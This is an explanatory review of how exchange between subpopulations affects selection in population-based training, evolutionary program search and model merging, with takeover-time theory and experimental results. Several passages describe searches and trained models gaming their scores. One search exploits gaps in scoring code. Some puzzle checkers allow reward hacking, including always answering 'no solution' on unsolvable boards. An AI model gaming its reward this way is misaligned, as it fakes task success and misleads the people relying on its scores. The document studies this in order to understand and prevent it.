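# How exchange between subpopulations shapes which traits are selected in population-based training, evolutionary search and model merging

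## What is selected and what is exchanged when a population of models is trained

Most AI models come out of a single training run, in which engineers adjust the weights of one neural network, the numbers inside it, until it does a task well. Population methods work on many candidates at once. They score every candidate, copy or combine the best ones, drop the rest and repeat the process. Engineers use these methods to tune neural networks during training, search for better computer programs, and blend existing models into new ones. The idea comes from biology, and computer scientists have used versions of it, called evolutionary algorithms, for decades.

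Designers often split a large population into groups that run mostly on their own and occasionally exchange candidates. Each group can then have its own hardware, and designers hope the candidates will stay more varied than they would in one pool. Exchange might spread a good solution sooner, but it might also spread something nobody wanted, such as a trick that earns a high score without doing the task. Whether it does either depends on what the candidates consist of, what the groups pass along, and what "sooner" means.

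### One turn of the loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, with the problem of connecting 50 points by as many links as possible without forming a triangle or a closed ring of four points. AlphaEvolve searches among short computer programs that each draw a figure, rather than moving links one at a time. A large language model writes new variants of the programs.

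Suppose the population holds four programs, A to D, and the score is the number of links minus a penalty for every forbidden triangle or ring. The system runs the programs, and they score 90, 105, 120 and 130. It replaces A and B with copies of C and D. The language model then edits the two copies, perhaps making one build a more symmetrical figure. If the edited copies score 112 and 141, the next turn starts with programs that score 112, 120, 130 and 141.

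The loop consists of variation, scoring, selection and copying. A copy keeps every line of code that the edit didn't change, so after one turn half the population carries features of D, including features unrelated to D's 130 links.

Systems differ in how strictly a member's score determines whether it is copied. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) models the chance that member *i* supplies the next copy as exp(Fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ), where F is the score and the sum runs over the whole population. A member one point ahead of another is about 2.7 times as likely to supply the copy, and a member ten points ahead is about 22,000 times as likely, so the scale of the score determines how strongly selection favors higher scores. Many systems use a coarser rule. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025), for example, ranks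 the members and replaces the bottom quarter with altered copies from the top quarter.

### What a member is

A member is whatever the system scores and copies as a unit. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced population-based training. In this method, a member is a network's weights together with its hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that govern how training changes the weights. Each network trains between selection steps. When a strong member replaces a weak one, the copy usually takes both weights and hyperparameters, and the system then makes small random changes to the hyperparameters. It does not randomly change the weights, which differ because each network's training has gone differently. The paper compares the method to "Lamarckian" algorithms, named after the theory that offspring inherit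 what their parents acquired during life. The comparison fits because a copied network starts with everything its parent has learned, good or bad.

In evolutionary program search, each member of the population is the text of a program, stored with its scores. In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt. A language model proposes an edit, a scoring function supplied by the user runs the edited program, and the result goes back into the database. The language model is not a member of the population, and selection acts only on the code it writes. That code can be a procedure that searches for a solution, which is mostly how Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve. They gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far and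 scored it on the quality of what it found, so a program's score depended partly on when in the run it appeared.

Model merging builds a new model from the weights of existing ones without further training, and the members of its population can be either models or recipes for merging them. The simplest merge is a weighted average, θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two models and λ lies between 0 and 1. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) searches over recipes, which specify how much of each model to mix in at each layer, or the order in which data passes through layers taken from different models. *Mergenetic*, a software library by Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), also treats recipes as the members. It turns a list of mixing coefficients into a merged model, tests the model, and assigns the test result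 to the list.

Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, instead keep an archive of complete sets of weights. Their method merges two models from the archive and adds the child if it outscores the worst model there. The child can then become a parent, so later mergers can build on earlier ones. A search over recipes, by contrast, always goes back to the same source models, so any trait of the result must come from those models or from the way they combine.

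### Subpopulations and what passes between them

A subpopulation is a group within which members compete and are copied; computing researchers call it an island and biologists a deme. Exchange means passing members, or parts of members, from one subpopulation to another. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) gives a general scheme in which each subpopulation runs its own loop and, every τ steps (the migration interval), sends selected members to its neighbours, where they compete with the residents for places.

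Topology means the pattern of which subpopulations send members to which. Its diameter is the largest number of migrations needed to get from one subpopulation to any other by the shortest route. Eight subpopulations in a one-way ring have a diameter of seven, since a member needs seven migrations to get from the first to the last. If every subpopulation sends to every other, the diameter is one.

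Migration copies a whole member into another subpopulation. *CUCo* (2026), which optimises code for computing and communication, copies the highest-scoring programs of each subpopulation into randomly chosen others at regular intervals. The programs are copied as plain source code, because a language model can start from almost any program and needs no special encoding to align one program with another. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also copies its best members, but between subpopulations connected in a fixed topology.

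Recombination makes a new member from parts of two or more parents, and model merging is one form of it. In program search, a language model recombines programs by reading several and writing a new one that draws on the ideas of each, as Liang, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvoMaestro*. Recombination counts as exchange only when the parents come from different subpopulations.

Exchange can move only part of a member, and the receiving side may be free to ignore what arrives. Doulazmi and colleagues use specialised subpopulations, meaning groups with their own task, data, scoring or selection schedule. Theirs differ in how often they run selection. When a better network arrives from a group that selects more often, the receiving group copies its weights but not its hyperparameters. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a language-model agent runs each subpopulation. The agent receives a periodic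 summary that includes strong programs from neighbouring groups, and it decides whether to use them. A trait could therefore cross between groups as an idea, even if the programs have no lines of code in common.

### The score and the goal

Selection is based on a score that is only a stand-in for what the designers want. Population-based training also relies on a second stand-in, the training objective, which gradient descent improves by adjusting the weights. The score used for selection is separate, and often measures performance on data kept out of training.

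Jaderberg and colleagues give a small example of the gap between the goal and what training optimizes. The goal is to maximize Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²), which is highest when θ₀ and θ₁ are both zero. Training can only optimize a substitute, 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²), where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. If θ₀ and θ₁ both start at 0.9, with h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 0, training drives θ₀ to zero but leaves θ₁ at 0.9. The substitute reaches its maximum of 1.2, while Q reaches only 0.39. Selection on Q can correct for this because the system can measure Q, even though training cannot optimize it directly. In practice, designers can rarely measure the goal itself, and selection then cannot correct for the gap.

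Georgiev and colleagues encountered this problem when some of their scoring code tested a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function staying positive, only at separate points, and the search exploited the gaps between them. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists new algorithmic structure, retuned constants, ideas the language model already knew, and overfitting to the scoring function as possible causes of a higher score. Scoring the program again on tests that were not used in the search can reveal overfitting.

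An unintended trait is a heritable property that the designers did not mean to select. A high score that comes from one lucky random draw does not count, because the program cannot pass it on. Unintended traits fall into three classes by their effect on the score, and the 50-point problem includes an example of each.

- *Traits that raise the score.* Suppose the scoring code tests only some sets of three points for triangles. A program that puts its triangles among the untested points gains links and pays no penalty. This is a scoring exploit, also called a reward hack: it raises the score without doing the intended task. Not every trait in this class is an exploit. A program that takes over all the memory of a shared machine may find better figures quite honestly, and its owners may still object.
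- *Traits that leave the score unchanged.* A program might leave stray files on the disk, which no test measures. Selection neither favours nor opposes the habit, so it spreads only through the luck of copying or by hitchhiking, that is, by sitting in the same member as something that does raise the score.
- *Traits that lower the score.* A redundant routine might waste time and cost a few links. Selection works against it, but the routine can still spread if it shares a program with an improvement worth more than it costs.

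A trait's class depends on the scoring function. For example, heavy memory use may lower the score if memory is penalised, but raises it otherwise. A trait can therefore change class when it moves between specialised subpopulations with different scoring functions.

### Three meanings of speed

"Exchange speeds up selection" can mean three things. The first is a shorter takeover time. This is the number of selection steps until copies of the best member fill the population, assuming no new variation arises. If the copies doubled at every step, the best member would fill a population of 64 in six steps. A step must be defined carefully, since some systems replace many members at once and others replace them one at a time. Borghi and colleagues set the rates in their model so that each member faces on average one replacement per unit of time, however the replacements are spaced.

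The claim may instead concern the chance of fixation, which is the probability that every member of the population ends up carrying a new variant, even if the members still differ in everything else. A new variant starts as a single copy, so an unlucky draw or a noisy measurement can remove it before it multiplies, even if it is the best in the population. Takeover time measures the number of steps rather than this probability, and a population structure could make fixation more likely but slower.

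Engineers usually care most about how many steps the search needs to find a good solution. Sudholt calls this the running time and counts it until the search first reaches a set goal, commonly the best possible solution. Reaching that goal requires new variation, which takeover time leaves out, so a short takeover time can be harmful. If copies of D fill the population at once, every later edit starts from D. If D is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere, the search may stall when a slower takeover would have kept a more promising program alive. *TIDE* (2026) describes the connections between subpopulations as governing this trade-off between the spread of superior traits and the survival of local variety.

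The number of steps also doesn't measure how much compute a run uses. Georgiev and colleagues point out that doubling the number of parallel threads in AlphaEvolve roughly doubles the rate of calls to the language model, so a run can finish sooner and still make more calls in total.

All three measures apply equally to scoring exploits and good solutions. For an exploit, they are the number of steps before any program finds it, the probability that it then spreads to every member, and the time it takes to reach them all.

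### Compared with what?

Suppose 64 programs are split into eight subpopulations of eight, and one program migrates out of each subpopulation every ten steps. A claim about the effect of this exchange needs a baseline, and there are two natural ones. One is the same eight subpopulations with no exchange. The other is a single fully mixed (panmictic) population of 64, where any program can replace any other.

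Almost by definition, takeover in a divided population with exchange is faster than in isolated groups but slower than in a fully mixed population. If the best program sits in one of eight isolated groups, its copies never reach the other seven, so takeover can finish only if the groups exchange programs. In a fully mixed population, copies can spread anywhere at every step, while in a divided one they must wait for the next migration to reach another group. Sudholt accordingly describes division as slowing the flow of genetic information compared with one large population.

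The effect of exchange on the other two measures is less clear. Without exchange, a variant that arises once has no chance of fixation across the whole population, so exchange can only improve its chance. Whether that chance is higher or lower than in a fully mixed population has to be settled by theory and experiment. Exchange could either raise or lower the number of steps to a good solution compared with isolation. Only one isolated group needs to find a good solution, and eight independent attempts may find one sooner than eight groups that keep copying one another's mistakes.

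Either comparison is fair only if both sides have the same total number of members and the same total amount of scoring. Comparing eight connected groups of eight with one population of eight mixes the effect of exchange with the effect of having 64 programs instead of eight.

The right baseline depends on the decision. An engineer considering connecting separate groups, or an overseer considering cutting the connections between them, should compare with isolation. Anyone about to divide a single population should compare with the fully mixed case. Ordinary population-based training is already fully mixed, since any network can copy from any other. Jaderberg and colleagues compared it with random search, in which networks with different settings train side by side and never copy each other. Their experiments therefore measure the value of copying, but not the effect of dividing the population.

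## Population-based training with subpopulations

Jaderberg and colleagues introduced population-based training (PBT), in which weak networks copy strong ones, and found that it beat random search. In later, longer runs on several tasks, networks that copied each other learned quickly but then stopped improving and fell behind networks that had trained alone. Researchers later developed two methods to fix this, both of which divide the population into subpopulations and control what passes between them.

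### The 2017 algorithm

Each network starts with randomly chosen hyperparameters and trains for a set interval, between one and ten million steps of play in the game experiments. The system ranks the networks by score and replaces each one in the bottom fifth with a copy of a network drawn at random from the top fifth. Later versions often use quarters instead of fifths. The system multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, so a learning rate of 0.0010 becomes 0.0008 or 0.0012, and training resumes. Networks in the middle of the ranking continue unchanged.

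Because hyperparameters change during training, population-based training (PBT) produces a schedule of settings rather than one best setting. On DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, populations of 40 networks reached 106% of human performance on average, compared with 93% for random search with the same number of networks. In a smaller test with 20 networks on four of the tasks, PBT beat random search on all four only when it copied both weights and hyperparameters. Copying hyperparameters alone did worse than random search on three tasks, and copying weights alone did worse on two.

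Jaderberg and colleagues also drew the family trees of two populations. In each, all the networks remaining at the end descended from a single initial network, though several other lineages had lasted a long time. In the terms of the previous section, that network's lineage had reached fixation. The researchers called the method "inherently greedy" and found that populations of ten or fewer could get stuck in local optima.

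### Why frequent selection favors short-term gains

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, shows the problem most clearly. A high rate lets a network explore widely but keeps it from settling into a good solution. Lowering the rate lets the network settle, which often raises its score at once but makes it less likely to find a better solution later. Good hand-made schedules therefore keep the rate high for much of training. PBT compares networks by their scores at the next selection step, so a network that lowers its rate early tends to be copied, and its copies inherit the low rate.

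Doulazmi and colleagues call this hyperparameter collapse. It reinforces itself, because networks that still have high learning rates keep losing to networks that are refining a solution already found. It can also happen quickly. Multiplying a learning rate by 0.8 ten times reduces it to about a tenth of its starting value, and a population that selects every million steps could do this in ten million steps.

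Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the loss in accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task. They trained new networks from scratch using the learning-rate schedules that PBT had produced. These networks classified 71.7% of test images correctly on average, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule. Since the new networks inherited only the schedule from the population, the lower accuracy must come from the hyperparameters and not from unlucky weights.

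Copying can also hurt performance when the hyperparameters are fixed. Repeatedly cloning the same few winners fills the population with near-identical networks around one solution, which Doulazmi and colleagues call diversity collapse. To separate it from hyperparameter collapse, they gave 32 networks the same fixed hyperparameters and let PBT copy only weights. On some tasks, the population performed worse than 32 networks trained independently. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying weights helped, but performance dropped once PBT also tuned the hyperparameters. Either collapse can therefore occur without the other. Adding networks does not reliably solve the problem. On Humanoid, the hardest of their tasks, ordinary PBT did worse with 64 networks than with 32.

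The model by Borghi and colleagues helps explain why the selection interval matters. For a very large population, they describe the density *f* of networks with weights θ and hyperparameters *h* by

∂f/∂t = T[f] + E[f],

where T is the effect of training and E the effect of selection and random changes to *h*. Suppose training is so fast compared with selection that the weights settle before networks are compared. Each *h* then has a definite average score, and the population's mean *h* moves toward the best value at an exponential rate, provided that there is a single best value and selection is strong enough. Frequent selection breaks the assumption about settling. It compares networks in mid-training, when the score reflects how much a setting helps now and not where it eventually leads.

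Better ways of choosing new hyperparameters don't remove PBT's bias toward short-term gains. Several variants replace the random changes with Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to predict good settings. *To be greedy, or not to be* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) showed that the mathematical guarantees for these variants lead to the greedy schedule, rather than to the best one as earlier papers had claimed. It concluded that no existing variant performs best both when short-term gains help in the long run and when they hurt. Selecting less often could reduce the bias, but poor networks would then use compute for longer. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025), by the same researchers, notes that the interval between selections can change results substantially and that engineers had no efficient way to set it.

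### FIRE PBT: scoring some groups on their rate of improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the population into subpopulations that are scored by different criteria. The simplest version has two. The "child" subpopulation runs ordinary PBT and selects networks for their current accuracy. The "parent" subpopulation selects networks for how fast they improve when trained with the child's hyperparameters.

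The system measures that with extra networks called evaluators. An evaluator copies the weights of a parent network and the hyperparameters of the best child network, then trains and records its progress. The system compares two such records from the point where both have reached the same accuracy, so a network that starts at a lower accuracy can still rank higher if it improves faster after that point. If the evaluator is improving significantly faster than the child network whose hyperparameters it copied, that child network copies the evaluator's weights and keeps its own hyperparameters. Weights therefore pass only from parent to child. With more subpopulations, the arrangement forms a chain, and a finished network has trained with the hyperparameters of several subpopulations in turn, typically with high learning rates first and low ones last.

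On ImageNet, FIRE PBT used 50 networks (four subpopulations of eight, plus 18 evaluators) to produce schedules that scored 76.5% when replayed, just below the 76.6% from hand tuning. A version with only 22 networks reached 76.0%, well above ordinary PBT with 50. These results don't isolate the effect of exchange, because FIRE PBT changed the scoring, the division of the population and the copying together. The method also assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better.

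### Four subpopulations that select at different intervals

Doulazmi and colleagues avoided that assumption in Multiple-Frequencies PBT by letting some networks train longer before selection. They divided 32 networks into four subpopulations of eight, which undergo selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps in a simulated environment. Over a billion steps, the fastest group goes through 1,000 rounds of selection and the slowest through 20. All four use the same measure of performance.

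When a group's turn comes, the system ranks its eight networks and sorts them into four brackets of two:

1. The top two, the winners, keep training and supply copies.
2. The next two, the survivors, keep training unchanged.
3. The third pair is open to migration, so better networks from other groups can replace them.
4. The bottom two are replaced by copies of the winners with slightly changed hyperparameters, as in ordinary PBT.

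The system compares the third pair with the best networks from the other groups, starting with the highest-scoring, and replaces a member of the pair only if the outside network scores higher. If the replacement comes from a slower group, the system copies both its weights and its hyperparameters. If it comes from a faster group, the system copies only the weights and pairs them with the hyperparameters of the receiving group's own best network.

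Suppose the group that selects every 25 units has two networks in the third bracket, with scores of 700 and 650. The best outsiders are a network from the fastest group, which scores 900, and one from the slowest group, which scores 800. The weights of the 900 network, combined with the local winner's hyperparameters, replace the 700 network. A full copy of the 800 network replaces the 650 network.

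The rule exists because a fast group that has fallen behind a slow one has probably been greedy, so it should restart from the slow group's weights and settings. A fast group that is ahead may have found something useful, or it may have cut its learning rate too early. The slow group therefore takes only the fast group's weights, which keeps the progress without the settings that produced it.

Doulazmi and colleagues tested the method on Brax, a physics simulator in which networks learn to control jointed bodies such as a two-legged walker. The system tuned two hyperparameters, the learning rate and a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. Every method used 32 networks, so the comparison is fair by the standard set out earlier. The table gives the score of the best network after a billion steps, averaged over the middle half of seven runs with different random seeds.

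| Task | Random search | Ordinary PBT | Multiple-Frequencies PBT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |

Ordinary PBT scored lower than random search on four of the five tasks and slightly higher on Hopper. On Walker2D, PBT led random search by 3,822 to 3,309 after 50 million steps, but over the next 950 million steps it gained only about 50 points, while random search more than doubled its score. In one PBT run on Humanoid, the score stopped rising after 340 million steps. Humanoid has strong local optima, such as running on one leg, and a network has to get worse for a while to leave them.

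Exchange explains only part of the improvement. Doulazmi and colleagues also ran ordinary PBT with all 32 networks on each of the four intervals separately. Most of the slower versions beat random search, so slower selection alone removes much of the greediness. The best interval was 50 units on Humanoid but 25 on HalfCheetah. The combined method matched or beat the final score of every single-interval version, and it learned faster on most tasks. Engineers therefore don't have to guess the right interval, but they still have to choose a set of intervals. A more closely spaced set did slightly better on two tasks and much worse on Humanoid.

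### Did exchange spread the short-sighted settings?

A learning rate that falls too early fits the definition of an unintended trait because copies inherit it, it raises the score that decides selection, and nobody wanted it. The network does perform the task better for a while before falling behind, so this is not a scoring exploit. Whether the early drop raises or lowers the score depends on the interval, since a network with a prematurely low rate may lead after one unit of training and trail after 50. This trait is unusually easy to study because engineers can read the learning rate directly and compare final results with and without the early drop.

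The most relevant experiment compares three versions of Multiple-Frequencies PBT: one with the asymmetric migration rule, one with a symmetric rule under which every migrant brings its hyperparameters, and one with no migration, which leaves four isolated groups of eight. The asymmetric version learned faster and reached higher final performance than the other two.

The asymmetric rule's advantage over the isolated groups is evidence that exchange can help a population find better solutions, at least under this rule. Its advantage over the symmetric version indicates that moving hyperparameters from fast groups to slow ones hurts performance. The most likely explanation is that short-sighted settings spread into the slow groups, which the rule was meant to prevent. But Doulazmi and colleagues compared reward curves, not the learning rates inside each subpopulation, so the spread itself is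 an inference. The symmetric rule could also do worse because the receiving group's best settings, which have already performed well over a longer interval, suit newly arrived weights better than the migrant's own settings, even if those are not greedy. Recording each group's learning rates under both rules, and tracing which ones came from migrants, would show which explanation is right.

Doulazmi and colleagues conclude that the asymmetric rule beats both alternatives, but they do not say whether symmetric migration, which carries the trait, is worse than no migration. Symmetric migration might still be worth having if the good weights it spreads make up for the bad settings that come with them.

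A low learning rate is not always bad. Doulazmi and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best Humanoid network after three billion steps. Its early ancestors came from a fast group, where the learning rate rose briefly and then fell. The lineage then spent a long time in slow groups, where the rate fell gradually. At the end, it passed to fast groups, where a sharp cut in the rate helped refine the solution. Cutting the rate this way ruins a run when it happens early, but it was useful in the last phase, so a rule that blocked all contributions from the fast groups would have lost this benefit.

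The rule blocks hyperparameters but lets weights pass freely in both directions, so it would not stop the spread of unintended learned traits stored in the weights, such as a one-legged gait or a trick that fools the scoring. This follows from how the rule works, but no experiment here tested it. Whether one-way transfer can serve as a safeguard therefore depends on whether the trait lies in the hyperparameters or the weights.

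### Population-based training of language models

PBT became known through its use in games, including StarCraft II, and spread slowly to language models. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) describe *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* as one of the first systematic studies of the method for several language models learning the same task. They trained eight copies of an open Qwen3.5 model by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program or another model can check, such as logic puzzles, mathematics and coding. The eight copies formed a single population without subpopulations, and the baseline was eight independent runs with the same compute.

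Their rules for copying are much stricter than those of 2017, partly because validation scores are noisy and partly because frequent replacement of weights reduces diversity. Only a model in the bottom quarter can be changed. If it trails the best model by a moderate margin, it keeps its weights and gets altered hyperparameters. It copies another model only if the gap exceeds both 5% of the best score and the standard deviation of scores across the population. It can copy a current leader or an older checkpoint that scored at least as well as the current best.

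On Nemotron, Nvidia's mix of mathematics, coding and other tasks, the population averaged 60.6% on held-out tests, against 49.3% for the independent runs. When Xu and colleagues allowed hyperparameter changes but no copying, the average was 52.2%, so most of the gain depended on copying. The population's lead over independent runs was far larger when training started from poor hyperparameters. In that case, independent runs on Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, collapsed and averaged 40.9%, while the population reached 76.4%. Copying without hyperparameter changes reached 70.1%.

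Copying improved the average more reliably than it improved the best model, which matters when only one model will be deployed. With well-tuned settings on Enigmata, the model with the highest validation score reached 78.1% on the test in the population and 78.0% in the independent runs. On the harder test set of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the model chosen from the independent runs scored 68.4%, compared with 64.2% for the one chosen from the population, although the population had the higher average. Copying also made the models more alike. With a larger model on Nemotron, the standard deviation of test scores across the eight models fell from 3.4 points to 0.6.

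In the Enigmata run that Xu and colleagues analyzed, the learning rate rose at first and fell later, with no sign of an early collapse, and the population kept its lead to the end of the 66 hours. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out greediness over longer runs, because PBT also looked good on Walker2D after 50 million steps.

*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) uses specialised subpopulations. Four "teachers" write programming problems and four "students" try to solve them. Each is an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared 7-billion-parameter model that stays fixed. Students are rewarded for correct answers. A teacher's reward rises with its student's failure rate but is zero if the student never succeeds, which discourages impossible problems. Every ten training steps, the system replaces the weakest quarter of each subpopulation with altered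 or merged versions of stronger adapters.

Castanyer and colleagues link the two groups through scoring rather than migration, so a teacher's success depends on what the students can solve. The adapters averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a test of recent competition programming problems, against 17.3% for a single adapter that wrote and solved its own problems. The single adapter had drifted toward trivial problems that it could always solve. Copying within a population was probably not the main cause of the improvement, since one teacher paired with one student beat the single adapter on most benchmarks. Castanyer and colleagues mainly credit the separation of roles. They matched compute per adapter, so the eight adapters together did about eight times as much training as the single adapter.

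Neither study tests whether copying spreads a scoring exploit through a population of language models. Before their main experiments, Xu and colleagues repaired the programs that check answers in 13 families of Enigmata puzzles. In two families of arithmetic puzzles, the checker had accepted operations that the rules forbade, which made reward hacking possible. In a sliding-tile puzzle, about half the boards had no solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" could earn about half the points. Xu and colleagues also trained models on the uncorrected puzzles, but only in independent runs. Training a population on the same puzzles would have shown whether copying spread these exploits from one model to the rest.

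## How fast a high-scoring variant spreads between subpopulations

Theory can predict how fast copying would spread any trait that raises the score, including a scoring exploit. The usual measure is takeover time, the number of selection steps it takes for copies of the best member to fill the population if no new variation arises. Takeover time depends on the selection method, how often subpopulations exchange members, how many they send each time, and which subpopulations are linked.

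### One pool of 32

In a pool of 32 members where copies of the top eight replace the bottom eight at every step, a variant that starts in one member can take over in six steps if it has a lasting lead, meaning that copies inherit the lead and no later change removes it. If the system copies each of the top eight exactly once per step, the number of members with the variant runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24, 32. It doubles until the variant fills the top eight, then rises by eight a step because only eight members are replaced each time.

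If the top two members of a pool of eight replace the bottom two at each step, the number of copies of the highest-scoring variant goes from 1 to 2, 4, 6 and then 8, so the variant fills the pool in four steps. That is only two steps fewer than in a pool four times as large that replaces the same fraction of its members.

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, worked out the general case for several selection rules. The simplest is tournament selection, which fills each place in the next generation by drawing *s* members at random and copying the best of them. Let *P* be the share of members with the winning variant and *Q* = 1 − *P* the share without it. A place goes to a member without the variant only if all *s* draws lack it, so

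Q(t+1) = Q(t)ˢ.

With tournaments of two, this becomes P(t+1) = P(t) + P(t)(1 − P(t)). The increase at each step is the share that has the variant times the share that lacks it. Growth is slow at first because few members can supply copies, fastest in the middle, and slow at the end because few places remain. This is logistic growth, and its continuous version is

dP/dt = cP(1 − P), with solution P(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − P₀)/P₀)e^(−ct)),

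where P₀ is the starting share and *c* the strength of selection. The continuous curve has the right S-shape but runs ahead of the step-by-step calculation early on.

Goldberg and Deb count takeover as complete when all but one of the *n* places hold the best member. For tournaments of size *s*, this takes about

(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

steps. With tournaments of two, the formula gives 6.8 steps for 32 members and 4.1 for eight, close to the figures for quarter-for-quarter replacement. A million members would need only about 24 steps. Within a fully mixed pool, then, size offers little protection against a fast takeover.

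### The same 32 in four subpopulations

The 32 members are now divided into four subpopulations of eight that exchange members every ten steps. The winner arises in the first subpopulation just after an exchange, so the next exchanges come at steps 10, 20 and 30. At each exchange, every subpopulation sends a copy of its best member to each neighbor, where the copy replaces the worst member.

The winning variant fills the first subpopulation by step 4, and the number of copies then stays at eight until step 10. If every subpopulation sends to every other, the other three each receive one copy at step 10 and fill by step 14. In a one-way ring, only the second subpopulation receives a copy at step 10. The third receives one at step 20 and the fourth at step 30, so the last subpopulation fills at step 34.

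| Arrangement | Members with the variant at step 14 | Step at which all 32 have it |
|---|---:|---:|
| One fully mixed pool | 32 | 6 |
| Four subpopulations, all connected | 32 | 14 |
| Four subpopulations, two-way ring | 24 | 24 |
| Four subpopulations, one-way ring | 16 | 34 |
| Four subpopulations, no exchange | 8 | never |

How subpopulations send variants can matter as much as which ones are connected. *CUCo*, for example, copies programs into randomly chosen subpopulations. If each subpopulation sends to only one other per exchange, the number holding the winning variant can at most double each time. Four subpopulations then need at least two exchanges, so takeover finishes at step 24 at the earliest, even though any subpopulation could have sent to any other.

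Each step in this example is a round of selection, and rounds can differ greatly in length. With Doulazmi and colleagues' selection intervals, four rounds of local copying would take 4 million training steps in the fastest subpopulation and 200 million in the slowest. A network's lead is also less stable in practice than in this example, because networks overtake one another as training continues.

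### Interval, number of migrants and topology

The example follows a simple rule:

takeover time ≈ τ × d + time to fill one subpopulation,

where τ is the migration interval and *d* the diameter of the topology. With an interval of ten and a filling time of four, a diameter of one gives 14 steps and a diameter of three gives 34. Rudolph (2006), in *Takeover time in parallel populations with migration*, derived upper bounds for one-way rings, two-way rings and any other network with a route from every subpopulation to every other.

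In *Growth Curves and Takeover Time in Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms*, Alba and Luque derived the rule for a one-way ring by modeling the high-scoring variant's share of each subpopulation as a logistic curve that starts one migration interval after the previous subpopulation's. The variant's share of the whole population is the average of these curves. When migration is rare, this average rises in steps, climbing steeply as the variant fills one subpopulation and then staying flat until the next migration.

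They also ran simulations with eight subpopulations of 512 members. One member had a score of 1,024, and the rest had random scores from 0 to 1,023. They chose each migrant by a tournament between two members, and the migrant entered the next subpopulation only if it outscored the worst member there. The table shows some of the takeover times, averaged over 100 runs.

| Migrants per exchange | Every step | Every 4 steps | Every 16 steps | Every 64 steps |
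|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51 | 72 | 123 | 457 |
| 8 | 34 | 42 | 118 | 454 |
| 64 | 20 | 36 | 116 | 452 |

At the longest interval, 64 steps, almost all of the time is spent waiting for the next migration. The variant needs seven migrations to get around the ring, which take 448 steps, and everything else takes only four to nine. Sending 64 migrants instead of one saves only five steps, because the variant has already filled the sending subpopulation and any migrant will carry it.

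The simple rule fails when exchange happens at every step. Seven migrations could take only seven steps, but takeover took 51 steps with one migrant per exchange. This is probably because the tournament draws from 512 members, so a single migrant rarely carries the variant until the variant is common in its original subpopulation. Sending 64 migrants makes an early transfer much more likely and reduces the time to 20 steps. The number of migrants therefore matters mainly when exchange is frequent.

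In *From Theory to Practice*, Osorio, Luque and Alba added the diameter of the topology to the takeover-time formula so that it covers networks other than rings. They then used the formula to set the migration interval, which their algorithm keeps adjusting so that takeover should finish near the end of the run. They first had to correct the formula, because it assumes that the best solution is present from the start and that no new variation arises, and neither is true of a real search. They tested the algorithm on a standard logic problem, which is to find true-or-false values that satisfy as many conditions as possible. One version, which tracked the spread of the best solution found so far, did significantly better than a fixed interval in 47 of 180 comparisons and significantly worse in one.

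### Migration can be a second round of selection

Subpopulations can send random members or their best ones as migrants, and each migrant can replace a random resident or the worst one. *Migration, Selection Pressure, and Superlinear Speedups* (Cantú-Paz, 2001) compares the four combinations and finds that choosing either migrants or replacements by score strengthens selection. Choosing both by score, the most common policy, makes a high-scoring variant take over fastest.

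To see where the extra selection comes from, suppose every subpopulation has eight members, starts with the same number of winners and receives one migrant. The table gives the average number of winners each subpopulation gains from the exchange.

| Policy | If 1 of 8 are winners | If 4 of 8 are winners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random migrant replaces random resident | 0 | 0 |
| Random migrant replaces worst resident | 1/8 | 1/2 |
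| Best member replaces random resident | 7/8 | 1/2 |
| Best member replaces worst resident | 1 | 1 |

Under the fully random policy, migration moves high-scoring variants between subpopulations without making them more common on average. Sending a copy of the best member or deleting the worst resident adds to the selection already happening within each subpopulation, because both choices depend on score.

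Always deleting the worst member of a population makes copies of the best one spread quickly. Goldberg and Deb analyzed Genitor, an algorithm that adds one new member at a time and deletes the current worst. Even if it chose parents at random, copies of the best member would at first multiply by about 2.7 in the time it takes to make as many replacements as there are members. Tournaments of two only double them. Goldberg and Deb suspected that this rapid growth made Genitor converge too early, which would explain why its designer had turned to larger populations and multiple subpopulations.

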